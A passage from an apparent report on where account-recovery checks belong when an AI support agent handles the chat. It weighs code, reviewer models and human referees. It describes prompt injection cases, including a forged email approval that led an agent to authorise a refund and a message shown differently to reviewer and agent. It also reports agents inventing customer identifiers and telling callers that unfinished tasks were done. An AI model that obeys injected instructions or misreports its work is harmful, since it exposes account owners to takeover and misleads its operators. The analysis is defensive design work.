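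A more sceptical model would have done little about most of these. They resemble the bug that Meta blamed for the Instagram takeovers.

Other attacks did use prompt injection. A forged approval in an email thread led an agent to treat a $4,200 refund as authorised. In another case, a company's agent cited a comment from the company's public forum as fact. Human approval did not always help, because an email could show a harmless message to the reviewer and a different one to the agent.

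Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not report how many systems resisted the attacks, and they leave most of the companies and models unnamed. Researchers who earn bounties also have little reason to write about failed attempts. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's findings therefore cannot show how common these flaws are or whether newer models would have resisted the injections.

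## Whether the check belongs outside the model

A company might allow a reset link to go only to an address that was in the account when the request began. It can put this rule in four different places.

- **In the model's instructions.** The company writes the rule into the text the model receives, and the model applies it in each conversation.
- **In a second model.** The support agent proposes a tool call, and another model reads the conversation and approves or rejects the proposal.
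- **In the tool's code.** The reset tool looks up the recorded addresses and refuses to send a link anywhere else.
- **In an outside identity service.** A separate system examines the claimant's proof and returns a signed result. The reset tool acts only if the signature is valid.

The support model and a reviewing model both take the claimant's words as input, so a good enough story can change either one's decision. The story can't influence code that looks up an address, because that code never receives it.

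An outside service signs its result with a private key, and the reset tool checks the signature with the matching public key, so it can detect any alteration. The result should name the account, the proof, the recovery session and an expiry time. Otherwise an impostor might reuse an old result, or a model might mistakenly attach one person's valid result to another person's account.

The service should also send the result straight to the company's server, because a copy in the chat could end up in a log. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can present it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

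### The argument for code

One argument for keeping the decision away from the model is that anyone can talk to the agent. Recovery exists for people who cannot log in, so the company cannot require a login before the chat. It can block obvious bots, but an owner with a new phone looks much like a stranger.

The next premise is that a model's refusals are probabilistic and attempts are cheap. Suppose an agent wrongly approves an impostor in 0.1% of conversations. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

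1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. The 0.1% average might come from one account in 1,000 for which the agent always fails. An attacker who picked an account at random and tried it 1,000 times would then succeed only 0.1% of the time. Variation between accounts always lowers the chance that repeated attempts will take over a randomly chosen account if the attacker learns nothing from refusals, but real attackers do learn from them. Variation also doesn't protect the platform as a whole, because an attacker who tries 1,000 accounts once each can expect one success whether or not the failure rate varies between accounts.

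The company could limit the number of conversations instead of moving the check. With five attempts per account, the impostor's chance of success falls to about 0.5%, which is still about a thousand times his chance with five guesses at a six-digit code. To match the code, the agent would have to wrongly approve no more than one impostor in a million attempts. To show this, the company would need about three million test conversations with impostors, without one wrong approval.

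The argument also depends on whether software can apply the standards' recovery checks exactly, and it can for most of them. It can determine whether a code matches the stored hash, whether the code has expired, whether the account has reached its limit of failed attempts, and whether two proofs come from different methods.

The case for putting the check outside the model is less clear for repeated identity proofing, because a face match is a statistical estimate and will be wrong for some people. But an inexact check is still valuable if the claimant cannot talk to it.

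An owner who has lost her phone, saved codes and mailbox fails every one of these tests even if she is telling the truth, and exact rules can't account for such exceptions. Somebody may need to consider her case, but that doesn't mean the agent in the chat should be able to waive the rule. If it could, impostors would tell the same story, and the number who got in would again depend on the agent's error rate. The agent can start a separate process for exceptions without being able to grant access to the account.

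The code also has to get its facts from somewhere other than the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, argues on its security blog for deterministic controls outside the agent and claims that manipulating the model cannot bypass them. That claim is too strong, because if the model fills in a reset tool's "identity verified" field, the tool's code can apply its rule correctly and still let an impostor in. AWS has an interest in the argument because it sells cloud services to companies that build agents, but that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

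### Two versions of a reset tool

Suppose a stranger tells the agent that he is Ben and has a new email address. One version of the reset tool takes an account name and an email address from the model, then sends a link to that address. The model can fill in both fields from the chat. Unless other code compares the address with Ben's record, the stranger gets the link.

Another version of the tool takes only a session identifier, which the chat software supplies. The claimant has already typed the account name into a form, and the server has stored it with the session. The tool looks up Ben's recorded addresses itself. The model has no field for an address, so it can't send the link elsewhere, even if it is moved by the claimant's story or makes a mistake. The stranger can still make the service send Ben a code he didn't ask for, which is a nuisance, so the company should limit how often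 anyone can start a recovery.

The session tool can enforce the rest of the recovery rules too. For Ben's account, it might work as follows:

1. The server opens a recovery record containing the account, the time and a copy of the addresses on file. An address that someone adds later does not count.
2. It generates a code, stores only the hash, and sets an expiry time. The model learns only that the server has sent a code.
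3. The claimant enters the code on a separate page. The server adds one to the account's count of failed attempts before it compares the code, and removes it again if the code is right. If the server compared first, an attacker could submit hundreds of guesses at once, before the count had time to rise. Starting a new chat does not reset the count.
4. The server waits for a second proof from a different method, such as a saved recovery code, or for a login with an authenticator Ben still has.
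5. The server lets that session, and no other, set a new password. In the same database operation, it marks the codes as used and queues notices to the addresses it copied at the start. The password cannot change without the notices entering the queue.

The agent needs only two tools for this, one to start the process and one to check its progress. It can still explain each step in the claimant's language and suggest where an old recovery code might be.

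The Instagram takeovers are an obvious objection to putting the check outside the model. According to Meta, the check that failed was ordinary code outside the model, and it was missing from one path. A bug like this can be worse than an unreliable model, because it lets in everyone who finds it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that the code contains such a bug, while a model that makes the decision itself fails in 0.1% of conversations. An impostor who tries once has a better chance against the code. After ten attempts, his chances are about equal. After 1,000, they are still 1% against the code but 63% against the model. Code is therefore the better choice when attackers can keep trying, but if it does contain the bug, nearly every attempt succeeds.

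The company can also reduce the 1% by testing the tool on two of its own accounts, and the result will stay the same until someone changes the software or its settings. Ten successful refusals by a model are much weaker evidence that it will refuse the next request.

A developer can also introduce the bug more easily in the two-field tool, which is unsafe whenever someone forgets the comparison. The session tool has no outside address to compare, so it doesn't need that step. It could still fail, for instance, if the agent had a separate tool for adding addresses to accounts. That tool would also need to require a login or a completed recovery record.

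### A phone agent with locked tools

*VAmoS Part Deux* tested a design close to the session tool. In 100 simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line, an agent had to verify the caller and then handle two to four requests. The agent asked for an account number, a full name, and one more fact: a postcode, the last four digits of a payment card, or the amount of the last bill.

The verification tool reported whether the details matched and how many attempts remained, but not which detail was wrong. After three failures, the agent could no longer try to verify the caller but could still transfer them to a person. After a successful check, the other tools worked only on the verified account and ignored any account number from the model, so the model could not verify one customer and then change another customer's account.

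The researchers ran 14 voice systems through every call three times. The agents respected the restriction on account access in 99.0% of graded calls, but made the required account changes in only 54.8%. The 99.0% doesn't measure success against impostors, because the simulated callers were calm or angry customers with real requests. An agent that never verified the caller could also pass if it disclosed nothing and used no account tools.

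Locked tools keep records away from the model before verification, but they cannot stop the agent from telling the caller an invented balance or ensure that it completes the task. The simulated callers believed they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but in 1,122 of these (54%) the agent had not met the task's requirements. In a recovery, an agent could tell an owner that it had frozen her account when it had not. Confirmations should therefore come from the software that made the change.

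The design also shows that a correct check still fails when the evidence is weak. Somebody who steals an electricity bill from a letterbox might find the account number, name, postcode and amount, and the code would accept these details every time. The software also compared names by their approximate sound.

Each simulated call also started with a fresh copy of the records, so a lock after three failures could not carry over to the next call. A real service would have to store the failure count with the account.

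### A second model as reviewer

A company can add a reviewing model without rebuilding its tools, and the reviewer can apply rules that nobody has turned into code. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in 2,970 simulated airline and retail conversations, some with a reviewer and some without. The tests used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with the same model serving as both agent and reviewer. The reviewer sent a bad tool call back to the agent with a criticism. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through.

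At best, the reviewer caught 94.1% of rule-breaking tool calls. But the agents never completed more than 5.3% of tasks without breaking a rule, and the review made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

The reviewer was not the main reason for the low completion rate, because even without one, the same agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks within the rules. The 94.1% figure is a poor guide to how much protection the reviewer provides. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks, where the agent broke a rule to complete 21.2% of tasks without a reviewer and 20.0% to 20.9% with one. Sah and colleagues point out that each rejection of a bad call counts as a catch, even if the system eventually accepts the call. But only 28 conversations reached three rejections in a row, so this repeated counting can explain little of the gap.

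Most of the violations in the retail tasks involved made-up identifiers. In one conversation without a reviewer, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the lookup tool accepted the invented identity. The tool was deterministic code, but the model supplied its inputs. Sah and colleagues recommend code that rejects any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. The session tool is stricter, because the model supplies no identifier at all.

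Stronger models make better reviewers. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) converts written company policies into flow charts. After each customer message, a reviewing model works out where every request stands on the chart and tells the agent what to do next, such as confirming the customer's identity before discussing a change.

Kang and colleagues attacked a GPT-5.4 agent with CRAFT, the automated attacker that lies to airline agents about details such as insurance. Attacks succeeded in 20.0% of conversations with no reviewer, 12.5% with PolicyGuard, which reviews only the actions that change records, and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. They ran 80 conversations with each system, so these rates correspond to about 16, 10 and 7 successes. The difference between the two reviewers could easily be due to chance. Even at 8.7%, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once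 about 60% of the time.

The researchers also ran 50 ordinary airline tasks four times each. Some required the agent to refuse a forbidden change, and others required it to make a permitted one. This comparison included ToolGuard, which uses only code.

| Guard on the agent | Forbidden changes handled correctly | Permitted changes handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard (code) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
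| PolicyGuard (reviewing model) | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide (reviewing model with flow chart) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The ToolGuard result suggests that code isn't always better. The agent with code guards made half as many permitted changes as the agent with no guard, although the two were equally consistent, each succeeding in all four tries on 19.2% of these tasks. Airline rules also involve fares, insurance and many special cases, so they are harder to program than a rule about where to send a recovery code. Still, a company should test its coded checks with genuine owners as well as impostors. A refusal should also tell the agent what to do next, unless that would help an impostor.

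PolicyGuide's gate is deliberately easy to get past. It blocks the first unauthorised change after a customer's message, then switches off until the customer writes again, so an agent that immediately repeats the call will succeed. If the reviewing model fails, the conversation continues without it. Kang and colleagues suggest stricter settings for some deployments and advise against using the system as the only control on high-stakes actions. Restoring access to an account is surely one of these. A reviewing model could usefully supplement a coded check, at about $0.40 per conversation.

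### Fixed rules applied to a model's answers

Another design, *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), divides the decision between a model and code. The model answers five multiple-choice questions about each proposed tool call, such as whether the action is risky and whether the user's request justifies its details. Code then applies a fixed list of rules to the answers to reach a decision, and denies any call that no rule covers.

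Ma and colleagues compared this with giving the same model the same information and asking it only to allow or deny the call. They tested both methods against prompt injection hidden in material the agent reads.

| Model | Method | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Fixed rules | 0.20% | 45.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Model's own verdict | 0.61% | 42.0% |
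| Qwen3-235B | Fixed rules | 0.00% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Model's own verdict | 0.25% | 12.8% |

Attacks rarely succeeded under either method, so the differences in security may come from a few cases. Qwen's gain in completed tasks is more impressive.

The researchers also submitted each of 50 queries to MiniMax-M2.7 20 times. Fixed rules applied to the model's answers gave the same decision all 20 times for only 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for the model's own verdict. The rules' decisions varied because the model's answers did. It gave the same full set of answers every time for only 6% of the queries.

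The larger problem for account recovery is that MetaPermit assumes an honest user. It looks for tool calls that conflict with what the user asked for. If a stranger asks the agent to send Ben's reset link to the stranger's own address, a tool call that sends it there matches the request. MetaPermit could still help when an attacker hides instructions in a forum post or an email thread, as happened in some of the live support systems that De Ceukelaire tested.

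Strict controls can reduce how many tasks an agent completes when it has to handle many kinds of work. In the same study, MiniMax-M2.7 completed 62.8% of tasks with no defence, 53.9% with MetaPermit, and 25.8% with CaMeL, a stricter design that separates planning from untrusted data. Account recovery has a few known steps, so a company can restrict the agent tightly without making it much less useful.

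### NIST's work on agent permissions

Separately from SP 800-63, NIST has started to consider what AI agents should be allowed to do. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments between February and April on a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The paper consists mostly of questions. How can an organisation give an agent "least privilege" (only the access it needs) if nobody can fully predict what the agent will have to do? How can an agent prove its authority for a specific action? What limits the damage after a prompt injection succeeds?

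These questions are easier to answer for a recovery agent than for most other agents, because the company knows in advance which actions the agent will need. It can give the agent tools to start a recovery and report its progress, but none that can write a new address. A successful prompt injection could then do little more than send unwanted codes.

The concept paper also proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and data come from. In a recovery, this would distinguish an address in the account's records from one the claimant typed into the chat, even after both had passed through the model. The paper lists SP 800-63 as a relevant guideline, but the planned project focuses on agents that organisations use internally, for example in security or software development. Booth and colleagues leave public-facing agents for possible later work and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources,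 such as a customer's own assistant.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST warns in its August blog post, which draws on those responses, that safeguards inside the model alone are not yet enough to handle the new security problems. It also mentions a standard way for software to refer access decisions to a separate policy system, which would suit a check outside the agent.

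The post also warns that people who are asked to approve too many of an agent's actions start to click "allow" without thinking. An employee who has to approve hundreds of password resets a day may do the same, so human approval of every tool call is a poor substitute for a coded check. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

The project is still at an early stage. Its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) NCCoE invites more comments on a rolling basis and has yet to release a draft project description. A company deciding now where to put its recovery check has to work from the existing identity standard.

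### Letting the model tighten a check

Models may detect fraud that exact rules miss. An impostor who has taken over Ben's mailbox and stolen his saved codes passes every check written in code, but he may get the name of Ben's town wrong or seem unusually eager to change the payment details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught nearly all the simulated housing scams with one false alarm, so models' ability to detect fraud is worth using.

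The company can use the model's ability to spot suspicious requests without letting it approve anyone. The service immediately approves a request only if it satisfies the coded rules and the model hasn't flagged it, so the model can never admit an impostor whom the code would have rejected. An attacker who completely controlled the model could suppress its flags, but the coded rules would still apply.

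Flags inconvenience owners. Suppose 10,000 requests satisfy the rules in a month and 20 of them come from impostors. A model that flagged half the impostors and 2% of the owners would stop 10 impostors but also flag about 200 owners, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. A flag should therefore lead to a short delay or a request for another proof, not a permanent refusal.

Ma and colleagues describe a similar system for agents' permissions, Progent, which can narrow them automatically but needs the user's approval to widen them. Account recovery needs a different source of approval, because the user in the chat is the claimant. The claimant should be allowed to do more only after identity proofing is complete.

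Whether an action tightens or loosens a check is not always obvious. Removing a flag loosens the check, so the model should not be able to remove one, even one it raised itself in an earlier chat. Choosing between recovery methods can also loosen the check if one method is easier to pass than the others, so the code should require equally strong proof whichever method the model suggests.

A freeze is the hardest case because its effect depends on who controls the account. If an impostor has already taken over Ben's account, freezing recovery hurts Ben, as any waiting period would. An attacker could also report the real owner as a fraud, or set off alarms on thousands of accounts to overwhelm the staff who review them. The software should therefore limit how long a freeze triggered by the model can last and let the owner lift it with proof from before the dispute.

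The company's staff may also loosen the check without meaning to. If the model seems to catch most impostors, a manager may decide that asking Ben for a second proof is no longer worth the trouble. R then grows, and the company relies on the model to flag impostors whom the old rules would have stopped. To guard against this, the company can test the coded rules with the model's flags switched off and require them to meet its security target.

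## Legitimate users who cannot pass the checks

A recovery process can fail by letting an impostor into the account (a false acceptance) or by turning away the owner (a false rejection). Stricter checks usually reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, so a company that counts only account takeovers will tend to make its process too strict.

### Weighing takeovers against lockouts

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 recovery requests in a year, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its process accepts 5% of the frauds and rejects 10% of the owners. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. The result is

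10,000 × 0.05 = 500 takeovers and 990,000 × 0.10 = 99,000 lockouts.

There are 198 lockouts for every takeover, mainly because owners make nearly all the requests. This ratio alone doesn't show that the process is too strict, because the company has to compare the total harm with that of an alternative. If an average takeover does harm T and an average lockout does harm L, the total harm under this process is 500T + 99,000L.

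A looser process might accept 20% of the frauds and reject 5% of the owners, causing 2,000 takeovers and 49,500 lockouts. Switching to it would add 1,500 takeovers and prevent 49,500 lockouts, so it would reduce total harm if a takeover is less than 33 times as bad as a lockout. If a lockout costs $20 and a takeover costs $500, the looser process costs less overall ($1.99 million against $2.23 million). If a takeover costs $2,000 instead, the stricter process costs less ($2.98 million against $4.99 million).

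The answer also depends on what share of requests are fraudulent. At 10%, the looser process would be better only if a takeover were less than three times as bad as a lockout. A process that works well in an ordinary month could be far too lenient during an attack.

Lockouts are harder to count than takeovers. The strict process rejects 108,500 claimants, and 91% of them are owners, but the company's records may not show which ones. Temoshok and colleagues recommend tracking an "estimated adjusted fail rate" for identity proofing, which adjusts for attempts the organisation suspects were fraudulent. But if the organisation wrongly suspects an owner, the adjusted rate won't reflect her lockout. They also recommend counting people who give up separately from those who fail, and comparing results by age, sex or region.

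### Who gets turned away

Some people could lose access to their accounts by losing their phone. Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users in January 2023 about their login and recovery settings. Ten of the Google users and 17 of the Apple users could have lost their accounts by losing a single means of access, which was their main phone in 26 of the 27 cases.

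The sample was small, and the Apple figure may be too high because the researchers left out recovery contacts and recovery through customer service. Still, the finding shows a weakness in NIST's sensible advice that services encourage users to keep at least two separate means of authentication. A service can't easily tell whether a user's code-generating app and texted codes are both on the same phone. Only eight of the 94 Google users had set up backup codes, which would have worked without the phone.

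Other account owners have the right documents and still fail. Fatima and colleagues tested five remote proofing products with the US General Services Administration, and even the best one rejected more than one in ten genuine users. One product did significantly worse for people with darker skin, and three others came close to the study's limit for that group. The group had 576 people, so the study could have missed a real difference.

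Everyone in that study had an identity card and a mobile device to photograph it with, so the results leave out some of the people most likely to fail, such as a homeless man whose papers were stolen. Fatima and colleagues argue that even a 10% error rate has to be judged against the alternatives, since visiting an office is less convenient and checking only a name, birth date and Social Security number is more open to fraud.

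Some account owners no longer match their records, for example because they have changed their surname or an injury has changed their face. A blind user may be unable to centre a document in the camera's frame.

An abusive partner may control the victim's recovery address or know every answer she could give. *SoK* (2024), a review of web authentication, notes that a victim who once shared a passkey with her partner's device may have to remove it from each website separately. If she misses one, he can still log in there and change the recovery settings.

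### Appeals that ended with a chatbot

News reports from 2026 describe what happens to people who cannot get past an automated decision. Most of the reports concern bans for breaking a platform's rules rather than failed identity checks, so they can't be used to estimate how often account recovery locks out legitimate users. But the account owners in these reports, like legitimate users who fail identity checks, needed a person who could look at the evidence.

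Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September, shortly after she found suspicious login attempts, according to Barrie 360's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She requested a review, and a chatbot told her it was unsuccessful. She could not reach a human, although she paid for a verified account that Meta says includes direct help from one. According to the headline of TechRadar's *'It feels almost sick to me'*, the AI closed her case without an appeal, but Barrie 360 reports a review of some kind.

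Athenia Rodney's case is closer to account recovery. Hackers seized the accounts of her group, JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Her documents could show who she was, but somebody also had to consider whether she controlled the accounts when the material appeared.

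Owners who lost accounts in the Instagram takeovers had similar trouble. CPO Magazine quotes one user who spent six hours trying to reach a human while Meta's support AI gave them four broken links. Outside help may not achieve much either. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline says Meta almost never replies to an independent body for social media disputes in the EU about people who say Meta wrongly banned them.

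Meta says in its defence that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. It also told the Times that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Both claims could be true and still not help someone like Rodney. A 13% reduction in the hypothetical 99,000 lockouts would leave about 86,000 account owners who need a way to get the mistake corrected.

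### Trusted referees, applicant references and redress

NIST requires credential service providers to document how they handle exceptions in identity proofing, including missing evidence, technical failures and users' mistakes. It recommends trusted referees for people who cannot meet the ordinary requirements at IAL1 or IAL2. Its examples include people with disabilities, older people, victims of identity theft, and people without a bank account.

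Suppose Ana married and took a new surname after opening her bank account. The app rejects her new passport because the name differs from the bank's record. A trusted referee meets her in a secure video session, compares her face with the passport and examines her marriage certificate. The referee must be trained to check documents, compare faces and recognize signs of social engineering, which NIST says may include distress, confusion or coercion. The bank records why it used a referee, who the referee was, what Ana presented and what the referee decided.

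If Ana had no usable document, her brother might act as an applicant reference, someone who vouches for a claimant's identity or circumstances. NIST requires the CSP to verify his identity at Ana's assurance level or higher, record his relationship to her and tell him he may be legally liable. This makes him more accountable than a recovery contact. NIST recommends that CSPs offer applicant references if the risk allows, and requires CSPs to support them for users under 18.

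Redress is the process for correcting a mistake. NIST requires it to cover both failed proofing and accounts that a scammer has compromised, and to be "easy for applicants to find and use". Temoshok and colleagues add that the instructions must be easy to find on a public website and that users must be able to track their complaints. A process that claimants can reach only by getting a chatbot to transfer them would be unlikely to meet these requirements.

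ATARC's *Implementation Guide* (2026), written by a working group for US federal agencies, says the human override that NIST requires is for use "when supplemental evidence is provided", a condition that is not in NIST's wording. The added condition matters to an account owner whose original evidence was good but whose liveness check failed in a dark room, because she has nothing more to provide.

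These measures do much less for Ben, whose account has no proofed identity for a referee to check him against. A person reviewing his complaint could still correct some errors, for example if the software rejected a valid saved code or sent his code to an address that an intruder had added the day before. If Ben has no codes, no working login and nothing else from before the dispute, the service should probably refuse him, even though he is telling the truth. Amft and colleagues found that some websites offered no support to users with free accounts, so someone in Ben's position could not ask for help there.

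### What the agent can do and what needs a person

An AI support agent could take on much of the work around an exception without deciding it:

| Task | AI support agent | Trained person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Explains the options in the claimant's language | Helps people who cannot use the chat |
| Unusual evidence | Opens the capture tool and lists what is missing | Judges whether the evidence is good enough |
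| Applicant reference | Explains the role and books a session | Decides how much weight the reference deserves |
| Complaint | Records it and reports its progress | Reviews it and can override the software |
| Signs of coercion | Alerts staff without telling the claimant | Decides how to continue safely |

The standard's clearest requirement that a human be available is in its rules on redress. Its descriptions of trusted referees and proofing agents only suggest a human. Still, the referee's job would be a poor one to automate first, because referees handle the cases that fixed rules could not settle, and a company will have the least test data for those cases.

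Even an agent that cannot approve anyone could do harm if it can close complaints, because a wrongful rejection could become final without a person seeing it. The software should let only staff close complaints and should give the claimant a reference number that works outside the chat.

Human review need not take a prohibitive amount of work. If all 108,500 rejected claimants asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 36,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 full-time employees. The 9,500 impostors among those claimants are a harder problem.

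### When impostors ask for the exception

An impostor without the account owner's codes has good reason to claim he has lost his phone, his email and his documents. Some support staff have waived reliable checks after hearing much less convincing stories. NIST requires organisations to prevent, detect and remedy identity fraud committed through the redress process.

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of the owners who reach her and 20% of the impostors. She restores access to 79,200 owners but lets in 1,900 impostors, raising the number of takeovers from 500 to 2,400. Almost four in five takeovers now come through the exception route, although the ordinary check is as strict as before. The route reduces total harm if a takeover is less than about 42 times as bad as a lockout (79,200 / 1,900).

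Even that may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes a fixed number of impostors. If news of a lenient reviewer attracted another 10,000 impostors directly to the exception route, she would let in 2,000 more, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 20.

Facebook's Trusted Contacts feature suggests how attackers adapt to a procedure meant to help users. It let users regain access to their accounts with codes from three of five friends they had chosen. *SoK* describes a scam that spread in 2017, in which attackers who had already hijacked one account asked the owner's contacts for help recovering it. The link they sent started a password reset for the contact's own account, and a contact who passed on the code lost that account too. Facebook later withdrew the feature without giving an official reason.

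### Delays and second reviewers

A company can make an exception route safer without closing it. Suppose it adds a waiting period and notifies the account's real owner, and that owners who see the notice stop 60% of the impostors a reviewer has approved. Suppose it also requires approval from a second reviewer, who is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors.

| Exception route | Takeovers | Owners still locked out |
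|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 99,000 |
| One reviewer | 2,400 | 19,800 |
| One reviewer and a waiting period | 1,260 | 19,800 |
| Two reviewers | 880 | 35,640 |
| Two reviewers and a waiting period | 652 | 35,640 |

On these numbers, the waiting period is the better first addition, because it prevents 1,140 takeovers without locking out any more owners. Owners still have to wait, which might be a minor nuisance for Ben but a serious problem for someone who runs a business from the account. Adding a second reviewer to the waiting period prevents another 608 takeovers but locks out 15,840 more owners. That is worthwhile only if a takeover is more than about 26 times as bad as a lockout.

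The 60% figure is the most doubtful assumption. *SoK* cites research finding that users often fail to recognise and respond to notices about login attempts. Sending a notice to every recorded address helps most if the owner checks those addresses separately. If she has a 40% chance of seeing each of three notices in time, and the chances are independent, she will see at least one about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6^3). If all three go to her stolen phone, the extra notices add almost nothing. An owner who has died cannot object, so a relative who knows enough about the account could wait out the delay.

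Notices can also hurt the person they should protect. If an abusive partner controls one of the recorded addresses, he learns that the victim is trying to regain her account, and he can object. The agent should therefore tell claimants, before sending anything, that every address on the account will receive a notice. An objection should pause the recovery and have a trained person review it, because an automatic veto would let the partner block her indefinitely. But the service can't skip the notice for everyone who reports abuse, since an abuser could make the same report to take over the victim's account.

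### Limited access and approval by two people

The company can also reduce the damage from each mistaken approval. For the first week or two after an exception, it might block the account from sending payments, messaging followers, or removing the old recovery addresses. If these limits halved the average harm of a takeover, the company could accept twice as many takeovers through the exception route without increasing the total harm.

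Limits work best against harms that the company can reverse. It can restore a deleted photograph from a backup, but it can't undo the exposure of a private message, so old messages should stay hidden during the limited period. The nurse who writes under a pseudonym could lose her anonymity in a few minutes, so her account is a poor candidate for any early access.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how people recover the keys to cryptocurrency and other financial accounts, finds that designers often leave unclear what state an account should be in after recovery. The same gap could cause trouble here if the service deletes the old authenticators as soon as it approves a claimant, because the real owner may then have no evidence with which to dispute the decision. Suspending the authenticators for the limited period would preserve that evidence without letting a thief keep using a stolen phone.

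Requiring approval by two people also prevents a corrupt employee from approving a friend alone, an advantage the table leaves out. This would help a company meet NIST's rule on insider collusion. But the calculation overstates the benefit of a second reviewer because it treats the reviewers' errors as independent. Two people who read the same forged letter may both believe it, and a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may hardly look. It would help if the second reviewer decided without seeing the first decision and checked at least one fact with an outside source.

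The right combination differs by account. One trained reviewer, a waiting period and limited access seem enough for Ben's account if he has some evidence from before the dispute. A bank could reasonably add a second reviewer for Ana, because an impostor could take her savings. Tom, the server administrator, should not get a remote exception. NIST's recommendation on trusted referees does not extend beyond IAL2, and his employer can have a colleague cover his work until he reaches an office for the biometric check.
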